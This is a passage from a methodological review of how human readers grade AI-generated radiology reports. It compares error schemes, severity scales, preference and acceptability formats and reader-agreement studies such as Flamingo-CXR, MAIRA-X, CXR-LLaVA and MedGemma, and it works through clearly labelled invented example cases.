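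A few researchers have asked readers to guess whether a human or an AI wrote a report. Ziegelmayer and colleagues showed four radiologists impressions written by a radiologist and by GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The radiologists identified the human impressions in 87 of 100 judgments. They also recognised GPT-4's impressions 87% of the time when it had worked from the image alone, but only 61% of the time when it had worked from a radiologist's written findings. Impressions they believed to be human scored 18.11 on average, compared with 13.41 for those they attributed to AI. The researchers interpret this difference as bias against AI. Readers could also have assumed that poor impressions came from AI, since GPT-4's image-based impressions were the worst in the study and among the easiest to identify.

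The spinal MRI readers also guessed. They graded 104 reports by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT, and their accuracy ranged from 65.6% to 94.4%. Those percentages are misleading because a reader who called every report human would have scored 83.2%. It is more informative to calculate the success rate for each kind of report and average the two, so that guessing gives about 50%:

| Reader | AI reports identified | Human reports identified | Average of the two rates |
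|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologist | 14 of 21 | 96 of 104 | 79% |
| Resident 1 | 3 of 21 | 79 of 104 | 45% |
| Resident 2 | 14 of 21 | 104 of 104 | 83% |
| General practitioner | 17 of 21 | 65 of 104 | 72% |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 19 of 21 | 79 of 104 | 83% |

Zanardo and colleagues conclude that non-specialists in particular had trouble telling the reports apart. But the surgeon did as well as the best resident by this measure, and the other resident did no better than chance. The board-certified radiologist's result warrants some caution, because the paper lists that reader under the same initials as one of the researchers who devised the scenarios behind the AI reports.

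Readers are worse at identifying the source of some other kinds of medical text. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts were 58–61% accurate on case reports and medical transcripts, while software trained for the task reached 97–98%. The texts evidently contained signs of their source that the experts mostly missed.

Researchers can make the source of reports harder to identify by putting them all into one format and length. But length and layout are part of what a doctor receives, so this also removes real differences in quality. Researchers can instead leave the reports unchanged, ask readers to guess the source of each one after they have finished grading, and check whether the results hold for the reports whose source readers guessed wrongly.

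### An early study with emergency physicians as judges

Huang and colleagues, at Northwestern University, wanted to know whether a report generator could help emergency departments at night. Hospitals without a radiologist on site often use teleradiology, in which a radiologist elsewhere reads the X-ray and sends a preliminary report. An in-house radiologist then checks it and writes the final one. The researchers compared both reports with one from their own model, which they had trained on 900,000 chest X-rays. The model also received the patient's previous frontal X-ray when there was one.

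The 500 randomly chosen X-rays each came from a different adult patient seen between January 2022 and January 2023. Six board-certified emergency physicians, with an average of 10.5 years in practice, saw the current and previous images, the reason for the examination and one of the three reports. The researchers had removed radiologists' comments on whether they agreed with the preliminary report. Each physician rated each case only once, so nobody compared two reports on the same patient. Every report received two ratings, which gave 1,000 ratings for each source.

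The physicians used a five-point scale that combined accuracy with text quality. A score of 3 meant that the report had missed something unimportant, and a score of 1 or 2 meant that an error would have changed how they treated the patient in the emergency department. The table gives the main results, with overall scores and probabilities estimated from a statistical model rather than calculated as plain averages.

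| | In-house radiologist | AI | Teleradiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.34 | 3.22 | 2.74 |
| Probability of no clinically significant discrepancy | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Clinically significant discrepancies, as counted | 51 | 76 | 72 |

The AI and in-house reports both scored significantly higher overall than the teleradiology reports, and did not differ significantly from each other. The probability of a clinically significant discrepancy did not differ significantly among the three. But the physicians flagged about 50% more discrepancies in the AI reports than in the in-house ones, so these results don't establish that the three were equally safe.

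The AI reports scored better overall than the teleradiology reports but had slightly more discrepancies. The researchers attribute the difference in scores mainly to style. Teleradiology reports were terse (one said only "normal") and often left out devices and normal findings, whereas the model had learned the hospital's own structured format. A scale that combines accuracy and text quality can therefore favour a report that is easier to use but no safer.

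Of the physicians' 52 comments explaining discrepancies in AI reports, 42 concerned a missed finding, nine concerned missing or wrong context, such as severity or change over time, and only one concerned a finding that wasn't there. The Flamingo-CXR error task would have counted few of those omissions. The physicians had the earlier X-ray, so they could also catch errors about change. In one case the in-house radiologist called some lung opacities "persistent", while the other two reports said they had worsened, and the physicians agreed that they had.

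The researchers also checked which reports mentioned any abnormality, taking the in-house report as correct. Of the 164 abnormal X-rays, the AI reports mentioned an abnormality in 84.8% and missed about 25, while the teleradiology reports did so in 91.5% and missed about 14. This comparison favours teleradiology, because the in-house radiologists could see the teleradiology report when they wrote their own.

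## Grading errors by type and clinical significance

The physicians in the Northwestern emergency study gave each report a single score, so the researchers could tell only from the physicians' written comments that most discrepancies in the AI reports were missed findings. Researchers can collect this information more systematically with an error scheme. A scheme combines a list of error types, a scale for how much an error matters and rules for counting. The choice of scheme affects how many errors a report appears to contain and which ones.

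### Four error schemes

The table compares the schemes from the Flamingo-CXR study, the ReXVal dataset and the MAIRA-X study with RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for peer review.

| Scheme | Error types | Severity | What readers check the report against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-CXR | A finding the reader disagrees with; wrong location; wrong severity | Each error is clinically significant or not | One frontal X-ray |
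| ReXVal | False finding; omitted finding; wrong location; wrong severity; a comparison that the original report does not contain; an omitted comparison that describes a change | Separate counts of significant and insignificant errors for each type | The original report |
| MAIRA-X | Omission (a whole sentence is missing); sentence error (the reader can fix it by changing an existing sentence) | Report scores 1 for a clinically significant error, 2 for insignificant errors only, 3 if acceptable | Current and earlier X-rays |
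| RADPEER | No types. Report scores 1 if the reviewer agrees, 2 for an understandable miss, 3 for something a radiologist should get right most of the time | Suffix *a* if the disagreement is unlikely to matter clinically, *b* if it is likely to | The images |

ReXVal has the most detailed list of the four. Yu and colleagues took 50 cases from MIMIC-CXR and found four candidate reports for each. Six board-certified radiologists, all co-investigators, graded the 200 pairs of candidate and original reports, each entering 12 error counts per pair.

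Radiologists wrote the candidate reports in ReXVal, although the dataset's description calls them "generated". For each case and each of four automatic metrics, the researchers selected the MIMIC-CXR training report that scored highest against the original. Most of the errors are therefore statements that a radiologist made about a different patient. They are useful for testing whether a metric agrees with radiologists, but their mix of types is a poor guide to what report generators get wrong. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reused all six of ReXVal's error categories for an automatic metric in which a language model finds and sorts the errors.

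RADPEER comes from ordinary hospital practice, where a radiologist who reads a new scan also scores a colleague's report on the patient's previous one. The number in a score rates how easy the miss was to make, and the letter rates whether it could affect the patient. A score of 2b means that the miss was easy to make but could well affect the patient, while 3a means that a radiologist should have avoided the miss but it is unlikely to affect the patient. Until 2016, RADPEER also had a score of 4, for mistakes that almost nobody should make, so older results are not directly comparable. Lim and colleagues used RADPEER to score both generated and original reports. The numbers are harder to interpret for a report generator, because they describe how difficult a finding is for a radiologist, and a model may miss something that any radiologist would see.

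Two studies can also use the same word for different errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an omission is a finding that appears in the findings section or the impression but not both. The annotators worked from the text alone, so their scheme excludes anything missing from the whole report. The MAIRA-X definition covers exactly those cases, so the two studies' omission rates cannot be compared.

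More categories give more detail, but they slow readers down and create more borderline cases, like the two pacemaker errors that Flamingo-CXR's readers classified differently. Sharma and colleagues asked their readers to correct errors and sort them into only two broad types, then had a GPT model classify the errors by subject. The model assigned 63% to disease findings and 34% to lines and tubes. This approach keeps the readers' task simple, although someone should check a sample of the model's labels.

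A second person can also check the readers' work. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, a junior radiologist marked errors, language models suggested others, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. The suggestions can reveal errors that one person overlooks, but they may also influence the senior radiologist, who sees them before judging the report.

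### Scales for clinical significance

A yes/no label is the most common measure of severity, but researchers set different thresholds for it. Tanno and colleagues and Ostmeier and colleagues required only that an error could affect care. RADPEER's test is stricter, because almost any false statement could affect some patient, but reviewers add a *b* only if the disagreement is likely to matter.

The *MAIRA-2* review used a three-level scale to grade errors. Of the radiologist's 25 corrections, eight had no implications for treatment, 15 had minor ones and two had significant ones. With a yes/no scale, the radiologist would have had to classify the 15 minor errors as either significant or not significant, which would have made the share of significant errors either 68% or 8%.

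This makes it risky to compare severity across studies. Roughly three-quarters of errors were clinically significant in the Flamingo-CXR preprint, compared with about a fifth in the MAIRA-X study (an average of 0.06 of 0.29 errors per report). Some of this difference may be real. But readers in the MAIRA-X study, unlike those in the Flamingo-CXR study, could also add missing details, such as an old, healed fracture, and each of these added to the number of insignificant errors.

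Researchers who want a finer scale can ask how soon someone would need to act on the correction: never, at a routine appointment, the same day or immediately. Readers will disagree more often about neighbouring levels than about a yes/no question, but the researchers can merge levels afterwards, whereas they cannot split a yes/no answer.

### What makes significance hard to judge

Readers without a clinical history have to guess the patient's situation, which can determine the grade they give an error. For example, doctors would only observe a small pneumothorax in a stable patient, but it may become dangerous within minutes if that patient goes on a ventilator.

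The ReXVal radiologists could not see the X-ray either. If the original report mentioned a small effusion and the candidate did not, they could not check whether the fluid was barely visible or nearly enough to drain. According to Ostmeier and colleagues, pairs of these radiologists differed by an average of 0.83 significant errors per report, with averages for individual pairs ranging from about 0.5 to 1.4.

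Readers must also predict what the next clinician would do, and a case from Sharma and colleagues' study shows how difficult this can be. MAIRA-X described a new neck catheter whose tip was in the axillary vein, near the armpit, and recommended repositioning it. The first radiologist placed the tip in the subclavian vein, the next vein towards the heart, and scored the report as having a critical error. The second accepted the position but added that the film had cut off a corner of the right lung, which counted as an insignificant omission. The third changed nothing. The tip is in the wrong place in either vein, and the report already advised moving it, so the first correction probably wouldn't have changed the patient's care. A reader could still call the error critical if they judged how wrong the statement was rather than its consequences.

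In the other case, an original report described a moderate pneumothorax, which had shrunk on a later X-ray after doctors inserted a chest tube. One radiologist added that the shape of the heart's edge suggested a possible tension pneumothorax (trapped air under enough pressure to stop the heart from filling properly) and classed the omission as critical. The other two accepted the report as it was. The warning could have been urgent when the patient had the X-ray, but the tube was already in by the time the radiologist wrote the report.

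Researchers can avoid some of these disagreements by telling readers whether to judge the report only on what was known at the time of the X-ray or also on what happened next. They can also ask readers to write down what a clinician would do differently after seeing the correction. If a reader can't name anything, the error is probably insignificant. An option for "cannot tell from this information" would separate real judgments from guesses.

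### One report under four schemes

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after falling on her left side. She has never had a chest X-ray before. The new one shows a small left pneumothorax, a small left pleural effusion and a slightly enlarged heart. A report generator writes:

> **Findings:** Small right pleural effusion, unchanged from the previous film. Heart moderately enlarged.
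>
> **Impression:** Small right pleural effusion.

The report contains four mistakes. It omits the pneumothorax, puts the effusion on the wrong side, overstates the size of the heart and refers to an earlier film that does not exist. Suppose a reader who knows about the fall judges all of them significant except the heart size. The false comparison matters because fluid in the chest after a fall may be fresh blood, and "unchanged" makes it sound old.

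| Scheme | What the reader records | Errors | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-CXR | Wrong location (side), wrong severity (heart), disputed finding (earlier film) | 3 | 2 |
| ReXVal | Omitted finding, wrong location, wrong severity, false comparison | 4 | 3 |
| MAIRA-X | One missing sentence, two sentences to correct | 3 | 2 |
| RADPEER | 3b | One score | Yes |

The ReXVal row applies the six categories to the whole report, and the MAIRA-X row covers only the findings, the section that MAIRA-X writes.

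The Flamingo-CXR and MAIRA-X totals match only by coincidence. Flamingo-CXR's scheme does not count the missing pneumothorax, arguably the most dangerous mistake in the report. MAIRA-X's scheme does, but it counts the wrong side and the false comparison as one error because they share a sentence. If a Flamingo-CXR reader also marked the word "right" in the impression, the total would rise to four errors, three of them significant, which would match ReXVal's numbers but still leave out the pneumothorax.

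RADPEER gives a report one score, however many mistakes it contains. The missed pneumothorax alone might receive a 2b, since small ones are easy to overlook. A radiologist should get the side right most of the time, so a reviewer who scores the report by its least excusable mistake will choose 3b. A report whose only error was the wrong side would receive the same score.

A small change in wording also affects the results. If the generated report had included "No pneumothorax", the Flamingo-CXR reader could have corrected it, and that total would have been four. Under the MAIRA-X scheme, the mistake would have counted as a sentence error instead of an omission, although the consequences for the patient would be much the same. *ReXErr-V1*, a dataset of chest X-ray reports with deliberately inserted errors, has a separate category for such false denials, which is useful because a clinician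 who reads "no pneumothorax" may stop looking for one.

### Rules for counting

The invented report names the wrong side twice, once in the findings and once in the impression. If researchers count both mentions, a model that repeats its findings in the impression will seem less accurate than one that writes a short impression, even if both models misread the X-ray in the same way. It is fairer to count the mistake once and record separately whether it reached the impression, which may be the only part a busy clinician reads. This problem arises for Flamingo-CXR, whose readers graded both sections, but not for MAIRA-X or in ReXVal, which uses only impressions.

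Sometimes a report contradicts itself, for example by describing an effusion in one sentence and denying it in another. The radiologist in the *MAIRA-2* review found one such contradiction and deleted the false sentence. In the totals, this appears as one ordinary correction, but a contradiction can leave a clinician unsure which sentence to believe. *ReXErr-V1* lists contradictions and repetitions as separate error types.

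A sentence can contain two errors, so researchers have to decide whether to count mistakes, sentences that need correction or reports that contain any error. The choice can greatly change how accurate a model appears. In Sharma and colleagues' study, 97.4% of the sentences in the generated reports were acceptable, but only 79.4% of the reports needed no changes. A model can also raise its percentage of acceptable sentences by adding safe statements about normal anatomy. Counting mistakes is the most informative method, but readers then need a rule for separating them. One workable rule is to count two errors if a reader could correct either one without changing the other. The wrong side and the false comparison in the example would then count separately.

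Error counts also depend on whether readers can record omissions. In the *MAIRA-2* review, 15 of the 25 corrections were for omissions, including the only two errors with significant implications for treatment. For 12 of these omissions, the radiologist had to add an entirely new phrase. Almost half of all the errors found would therefore have been missed if the radiologist couldn't insert text. *ReFiSco*, a small dataset of generated and human-written reports, avoided this problem by letting experts insert new lines as well as delete or replace existing ones.

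Readers who can insert text need to know what belongs in a report, because they could always add something else. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, three radiologists graded the same original report. One added a healed fracture of the upper arm, another added the normal finding that there was no free air under the diaphragm, and the third accepted the report unchanged. Both additions counted as insignificant omissions. Researchers can make grading more consistent by listing in advance what every report must cover, such as the position of each tube, and counting an unmentioned normal finding as an omission only if it is on the list.

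They also need a rule for missing details. In another of Sharma and colleagues' examples, MAIRA-X's report mentioned that a central line had moved but not that its tip was looped back on itself. A radiologist added a whole sentence describing the loop and recommending repositioning. The missing detail counted as a sentence error because the report already mentioned the line, although other researchers might reasonably call it an omission.

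### What a breakdown by type can reveal

In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, Harrabi, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions about error types to find out why cardiologists rejected some AI reports. Their model, DeepCORO-CLIP, interprets coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of the heart's arteries that cardiologists take after injecting dye to look for narrowings. The researchers compared the model's reports with those of the operators, the cardiologists who had performed the procedures.

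Two other cardiologists graded reports on 288 angiograms without knowing who or what had written them. They saw one report at a time, all in the same format. They rated each report as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and answered separate questions about whether it identified the most important lesion, missed an important finding or invented one.

| | AI reports (174 evaluations) | Operators' reports (191 evaluations) |
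|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 24% | 12% |
| Invented finding | 17% | 14% |
| Missed an important finding | 24% | 16% |
| Identified the most important lesion | 67% | 89% |

The AI reports were unacceptable twice as often. Invented findings do not explain this, because they were about as common in the operators' reports (P = 0.38). Missed findings are a more likely explanation, although the difference in how often they occurred could be due to chance (P = 0.088). Harrabi and colleagues traced almost every unacceptable AI report to a severe narrowing that the model had missed near the start of a major artery, where a blockage threatens a large part of the heart muscle. The clearest difference is in the last row (P = 0.001), but it covers only the evaluations in which the reader answered that question, about 72 for the AI and 90 for the operators.

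The general question about missed findings probably showed less because it combined misses of very different importance. Readers flagged an important miss in 31 evaluations of operators' reports but rated only 22 of those reports unacceptable, so at least nine reports with such a miss were still acceptable. The researchers had also enriched the sample with serious disease, which gave both the model and the operators more to miss. The two readers often disagreed about which reports were unacceptable, so these percentages could differ with other readers.

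Missed findings also accounted for most of the gap between MAIRA-X's reports and the originals. Omissions occurred in 12.7% of generated reports and 8.0% of originals, while sentence errors were almost equally common in both. The researchers identified a likely cause of missed findings in the angiography model, DeepCORO-CLIP. The model estimates the probability of a serious narrowing in each section of artery, and the software reports a narrowing only if its probability is at least 50%. At this threshold, the model detected 51% of serious narrowings in the left main artery, which supplies much of the heart, and 68% of those it reported were real. With a much lower threshold, it would have detected 87%, but only 32% of the reported narrowings would have been real.

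The test set contained 4,828 angiograms, 371 of them with a serious narrowing of the left main artery. By these percentages, the lower threshold would reduce missed narrowings from about 180 to 50 but increase false alarms from about 90 to 690. Total errors would more than double, although the most dangerous kind would become much rarer. The researchers chose the lower threshold using the same angiograms, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new patients. A cardiologist who checks every reported narrowing against the films might prefer the lower threshold, but anyone who relied on the reports alone would face hundreds of false alarms.

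## Asking which report is better or good enough

The cardiologists who graded DeepCORO-CLIP's reports also rated each report overall as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers collect such overall judgments in several formats, which can give very different impressions of the same reports.

| Format | What the reader does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice without a tie | Picks one of two reports | Small but consistent preferences | Whether the reports were practically equal |
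| Pairwise choice with a tie | Picks one or calls them equal | How often a generated report is at least as good as the original | Whether equal reports were both good or both poor |
| Ranking | Puts three or more reports in order | How several models compare with each other and with the original | How far apart neighbouring reports are |
| Acceptability classes | Says how much revision one report needs | Whether someone could use the report | Whether a colleague's report would do better |
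| Quality scales | Scores clarity, completeness and so on separately | Where a report is weak | How much each quality matters to the reader |
| Decision-based comparison | Judges whether two reports would lead to the same care | Whether the differences matter to the patient | What a treating doctor would really do |

### Forced choices and rankings

Readers in the Flamingo-CXR preference test could say that neither report was better. Without that option, a reader who sees no difference has to pick a report anyway, and the pick then counts as a preference. Suppose readers truly prefer the generated report in a share *a* of cases, see no difference in a share *t*, and split those undecided cases evenly. The generated report then wins in a share

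$$W=a+\frac{t}{2}$$

but it is at least as good as the original in a share *a* + *t*, which equals *W* + *t*/2.

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* describes a 2023 evaluation of Med-PaLM M in which four thoracic radiologists in India split 246 cases between them after practising on 25 others. For each case, one radiologist ranked four versions of the findings section by overall quality: the original and one from each of three sizes of the model (12, 84 and 562 billion parameters). The 84-billion-parameter model ranked above the original in 40.5% of cases, the smallest in 34.05% and the largest in 32.0%.

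If the radiologists saw a real difference in every case, they found the best model's text at least as good as the original in 40.5% of cases. But if they saw no difference in 40% of cases and ranked each text first in half of those, they preferred the generated text in only 20.5% of all cases and found it at least as good in 60.5%. The rankings are consistent with both possibilities, so the 40.5% is not comparable with Flamingo-CXR's "equivalent or better" percentages, which include ties.

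Only one radiologist ranked each case, which adds more uncertainty. Sampling 246 cases gives the 40.5% a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and each radiologist's own figure, from about 62 cases, has a margin of about 12. Neither margin accounts for how differently another radiologist might have ranked the same four texts. Such disagreement is plausible, because all four radiologists graded every generated text in a separate error task and often marked different passages. The 40.5% is also the best of three results, so it is probably somewhat too high.

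In their review, Tran and colleagues summarise the result as 40.5% of the model's reports being preferred over the originals. They don't mention the ranking, the single reader or the two model sizes that did worse.

Rankings can also produce impressive figures for AI simply because several generated texts compete with one original. The radiologists ranked the original first in 37.14% of cases, more often than any single model's text. One of the three generated texts therefore came first in almost 63% of cases, which is less than the 75% expected if all four texts had been equally good.

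### Acceptability classes

A reader can judge whether a report is good enough without comparing it with another. Lee, Youn and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source report generator this way in *CXR-LLaVA*. They randomly chose 25 normal and 25 abnormal X-rays from a public Indiana University collection. Three radiologists graded each X-ray's generated and original reports in random order, which gave 150 readings for each source.

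| Class | CXR-LLaVA | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable without revision | 77 (51.3%) | 81 (54.0%) |
| Acceptable after minor revision | 32 (21.3%) | 45 (30.0%) |
| Acceptable after major revision | 8 (5.3%) | 6 (4.0%) |
| Unacceptable | 33 (22.0%) | 18 (12.0%) |

Readers rejected the model's reports almost twice as often as the radiologists', although the model trails by less than three percentage points in the top row. That row covers only about half of the readings and treats all other reports alike, whether they need one word changed or could hurt someone. In the 69 readings where an original report was not acceptable as it stood, readers asked only for a minor revision in 45 and rejected the report in 18. For CXR-LLaVA, they asked for a minor revision in 32 of 73 such readings and rejected the report in 33.

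Lee and colleagues count reports that needed no revision or only minor revision as "successful autonomous reporting." The model's reports met this standard in 72.7% of readings and the original reports in 84.0%, a statistically significant difference. The word "autonomous" is too generous, because nobody would make the minor revisions if the system worked unsupervised. For that use, the relevant figures are the 51.3% of readings in which the model's report needed no revision and, above all, the 22.0% in which readers rejected it.

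The rejections may partly reflect known weaknesses of the model. Its developers had removed all mentions of tubes and other devices from the training reports, so it does not describe them. It also detected only 7% of the pneumothoraces in the Indiana collection. But the sample is small, and the 33 rejections could be 11 reports that all three radiologists rejected or 33 that only one did, which would support quite different conclusions about the model.

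The Seoul emergency-department study by Lim and colleagues has a similar pattern in a larger sample. For patients whose original reports came from board-certified radiologists, readers accepted 37.5% of MAIRA-2's reports and 38.1% of the originals without revision. With at most minor revision, they accepted 64.7% of MAIRA-2's reports and 71.7% of the originals. MAIRA-2's reports received the worst RADPEER score, 3b, in 26.1% of readings, compared with 15.8% for the originals.

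### Scores for separate qualities

Quality scales can show why a reader likes or dislikes a report. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), ten clinicians used them to grade impressions for 200 CT reports on cancer patients, without knowing the source. Each report had three versions of the impression: the radiologist's own, one from a commercial model trained on the hospital's reports, and one from a general-purpose language model. Some of the researchers work for Rad AI, which sells software for drafting impressions, so they had an interest in the commercial model doing well.

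The table gives the results for the four radiologists who wrote the original reports. The scales run from 1 to 3. The last row is calculated from the differences in preference that the study reports, assuming that each radiologist chose exactly one version per case.

| | Original | Commercial model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Completeness | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.95 |
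| Conciseness | 2.75 | 2.84 | 1.30 |
| Average length in words | 41 | 34 | 75 |
| Preferred | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4% |

The radiologists considered the general-purpose model's impressions as correct as their own and slightly more complete, but almost never chose them, perhaps because they scored lower for conciseness. Three other radiologists, who had not written any of the reports, chose the general-purpose model's impressions somewhat more often, in about 14% of cases. Oncologists had no clear preference among the three sets of impressions.

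Scoring each section separately can also show which part of a report is weak. In the spinal MRI study by Zanardo and colleagues, the board-certified radiologist gave the conclusions a median score of 2 in the AI reports and 4 in the human reports, but scored the descriptions of the scanning technique the same in both. An overall preference for the human reports would not have shown that the technique sections were rated equally.

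Average scores are a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. If a model wrote 200 impressions and one missed a cancer, a reader might lower that impression's correctness score from 3 to 1. The average would fall by 0.01, no more than the smallest difference between the correctness scores in the table.

### Comparing the likely decisions

Some researchers ask readers whether the choice of report would change what happens to the patient. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the journal paper on Google's MedGemma models. An American cardiothoracic radiologist compared generated and original reports for 306 MIMIC-CXR cases while looking at the X-rays. The radiologist judged 81% of the generated reports likely to lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one. The radiologist also rated 68%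 of the generated reports on normal cases and 49% of those on abnormal cases as equal to or better than the originals in overall quality.

Across all cases, the share of equal or superior reports must be between 49% and 68%. So in at least 13% of cases, and perhaps as many as 32%, the radiologist thought the generated report was worse but did not expect the difference to affect care. An ordinary preference test would have counted all of these as losses for the model. The remaining 19% of generated reports, about 58 in this sample, did not meet even the decision standard.

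The 81% is based on one radiologist's predictions, since no treating doctor made a decision from either report. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the radiologist also knew which reports came from the model, although the researchers had asked the radiologist to be neutral. Two reports could also lead to the same wrong decision, for example if both missed a pneumonia.

Sellergren and colleagues describe the result as superior to that of the larger Med-Gemini model, for which the equivalent figure was 73%. The eight-point gap is weak evidence of superiority because it comes from separate evaluations, one of which used a single unblinded reader. Med-Gemini's results also depend greatly on the standard used. In *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*, 57% of its reports on normal American cases and 43% on abnormal ones were at least as good as the original reports, but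 72% of all its American reports were clinically acceptable.

*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) used a simpler version of the decision question to check whether a reworded report kept the original's meaning. Radiologists rated two reports as equivalent if a treating doctor would take the same findings and decisions from both. They rated differences of style, terminology or detail that would not affect care as minor discrepancies, and anything that could change a decision as a major one. If two ratings disagreed, a third radiologist gave an independent rating. This scale separates differences of style from those that could affect care, but it doesn't measure which report is better, so a study of report generators would need another question for that.

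### How the wording changes the answer

Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, asked the same physicians two questions about the same texts and got nearly opposite answers. They had ChatGPT-4 simplify ten mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from a hospital in Milan, each in 50 words. Ten breast radiologists and ten physicians from other specialties compared each simplified version with the original, for a total of 200 evaluations.

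The physicians personally preferred the radiologist's report in 74% of evaluations, but they judged the AI version better for patients in 81%. So in at least 55% of evaluations, a physician preferred the radiologist's report but considered the AI version better for the patient. If the physicians had been asked only "Which report is better?", each would have had to decide whose needs to consider, and the result could have favoured either version.

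The study is a limited test of quality. It covers only ten pairs of reports, and the physicians knew which version came from the AI, so their answers may reflect what they think AI is good for. And ChatGPT-4 was rewriting a radiologist's text rather than interpreting an image. The point about wording still holds, because the physicians, the texts and their knowledge of the source were the same for both questions.

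A preference question should specify who will use the report and for what purpose. For a drafting tool, researchers could ask a radiologist, "Which report would you rather start from?" For reports that go straight to an emergency department, they could ask an emergency doctor, "Which report would you rather have when deciding whether to admit this patient?"

### Why readers may prefer a less accurate report

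Readers can penalise only the errors they notice, but they see length and style immediately. Magni and colleagues also showed the ten pairs to 314 patients without revealing the source. The patients preferred the AI version in 63.3% of evaluations and found it easier to understand. But the physicians had rated the AI version only slightly or moderately correct in 28% of their evaluations, and potentially misleading in 10.5%. The patients had neither the images nor the medical training to check it. Their preference was about as strong for the most suspicious category of findings (62.4%), where a misleading summary could do the most harm.

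Clinicians who can see the image are better able to judge a report, but they can still overrate it. In the Northwestern emergency study, physicians scored the AI reports above the terser teleradiology reports, even though they flagged at least as many clinically significant discrepancies in the AI reports. A report that mentions every organ looks thorough, so a reader may trust it more, even if one of its reassuring statements is false.

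Length can also count against a report, as it did for the general-purpose model in the study by Phadke and colleagues. The model's impressions averaged 6.3 separate items, compared with 2.9 in the originals. A radiologist who dislikes long impressions might choose a shorter one that leaves out something important.

A confident tone can have a similar effect. In an invented example, one report reads "Right lower lobe pneumonia" and another reads "Opacity at the right lung base, which could be infection or collapse". The first is clearer and easier to act on. But if the X-ray cannot distinguish infection from collapse, the second is more accurate, and a reader who never learns the final diagnosis cannot discover that the confident report was wrong.

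Readers may also favour the style they know. The commercial model in Phadke and colleagues' study had learned from the hospital's own reports, and the radiologists chose its impressions far more often than the general-purpose model's, although they rated both about equally correct. The MedGemma researchers evaluated a version of their model that followed the style of the MIMIC-CXR reports more closely than the version trained further for general use. Readers might therefore have rated the general-use version lower, even if it interpreted X-rays equally well.

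### What preference adds

Researchers who distrust preference ratings and count only errors can miss important differences between reports. An error count would have shown little difference between the general-purpose model's impressions and the originals, and a hospital that relied on it might have bought software that its radiologists would hardly ever choose to use. When readers in that study explained their ratings, half of their comments concerned the level of detail and another 24% concerned clarity, specificity or priorities. Most error schemes have no category for a report that lists an urgent finding fifth, after four trivial ones, even though a busy doctor could miss it.

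Readers choosing between two reports can also weigh several trivial mistakes, such as wrong heart sizes, against one missed pneumothorax. Adding the errors into a total would require a formula for how many of those mistakes equal the missed pneumothorax. Comparing reports side by side can also reveal missing detail that readers overlook in a single report, as may have happened in the Flamingo-CXR study.

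Reader preference and error counts sometimes agree. Of the three Med-PaLM M versions compared, the one readers preferred most also had the fewest clinical errors (0.25 per report, versus 0.28 and 0.29), although these differences could be due to chance. When the measures disagree, researchers need both to tell whether readers preferred a report because it was better or despite its errors.

### Collecting both

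Researchers already combine these measures in some studies. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, which compares reports by junior radiologists with and without AI drafts, includes quality scores, a pairwise preference test and RADPEER scores. To make the results easier to interpret together, researchers could collect them in this order:

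1. The reader looks at the image and notes the main findings before seeing any report.
2. The reader grades one report at a time, marks errors and omissions, and says whether the report is usable as it stands, after changes to the wording, after changes to the medical content, or not at all.
3. In a later session, the reader sees both reports side by side and chooses one, or says that they are equally good or equally poor. The question names the user and the purpose.
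4. The reader ticks the main reason for the choice, such as a wrong finding, a missing finding, length, clarity or the advice given.
5. The reader says whether the choice between the two reports would change the patient's care.

The first step makes it harder for a fluent report to influence what the reader sees in the image. If readers grade errors before stating a preference, they may give a mistake they have just marked more weight in the comparison. A gap between sessions reduces this effect, and researchers with enough readers can avoid it by giving the two tasks to different people. The fourth step should be compulsory. Phadke and colleagues made comments optional, and only 150 of 680 ratings included one, so the reasons they collected may not represent the reasons behind the other ratings.

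Researchers should publish results for every acceptability class, including rejected reports, and cross-tabulate preferences with errors. The following table does this for 100 invented cases.

| Clinically significant error in | Generated report preferred | Equal | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither report | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Only the generated report | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Only the original report | 8 | 1 | 2 |
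| Both reports | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Readers judged the generated report equal or better in 65 of the 100 cases, but in seven of those 65, only the generated report contains a clinically significant error. Those seven are the cases to reread first, along with the readers' reasons. If the readers noticed the error and still chose the report for its clarity, they may have considered the error less serious than its label suggests. If they overlooked it, a doctor who relied on the report could overlook it too.

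## Measuring how far readers agree

Other readers might have graded the 100 cases in the last table differently. To measure how much readers disagree, researchers need several people to grade each report independently. In their 2025 study of MAIRA-X, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft and Mayo Clinic had three radiologists grade every report, and they published the disagreements as well as the results.

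### The MAIRA-X reader study

The study used one chest X-ray from each of 600 patients at Mayo Clinic's Rochester campus. The researchers matched half of the X-rays, the Target Set, to the patients they expected the system to serve in intensive care, the emergency department and inpatient wards. In the Target Set, 79.3% of the X-rays showed no lines or tubes. Every X-ray in the other half, the L&T Set, showed at least one, and the researchers deliberately included rare and misplaced ones.

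Six senior radiologists and three third-year residents graded the reports in three groups, each with two seniors and a resident. Each report went to one group, for a total of 1,800 readings of MAIRA-X's reports and 1,800 of the originals. The readers did not know who or what had written a report. They saw each report split into sentences, together with the current X-rays and any earlier ones.

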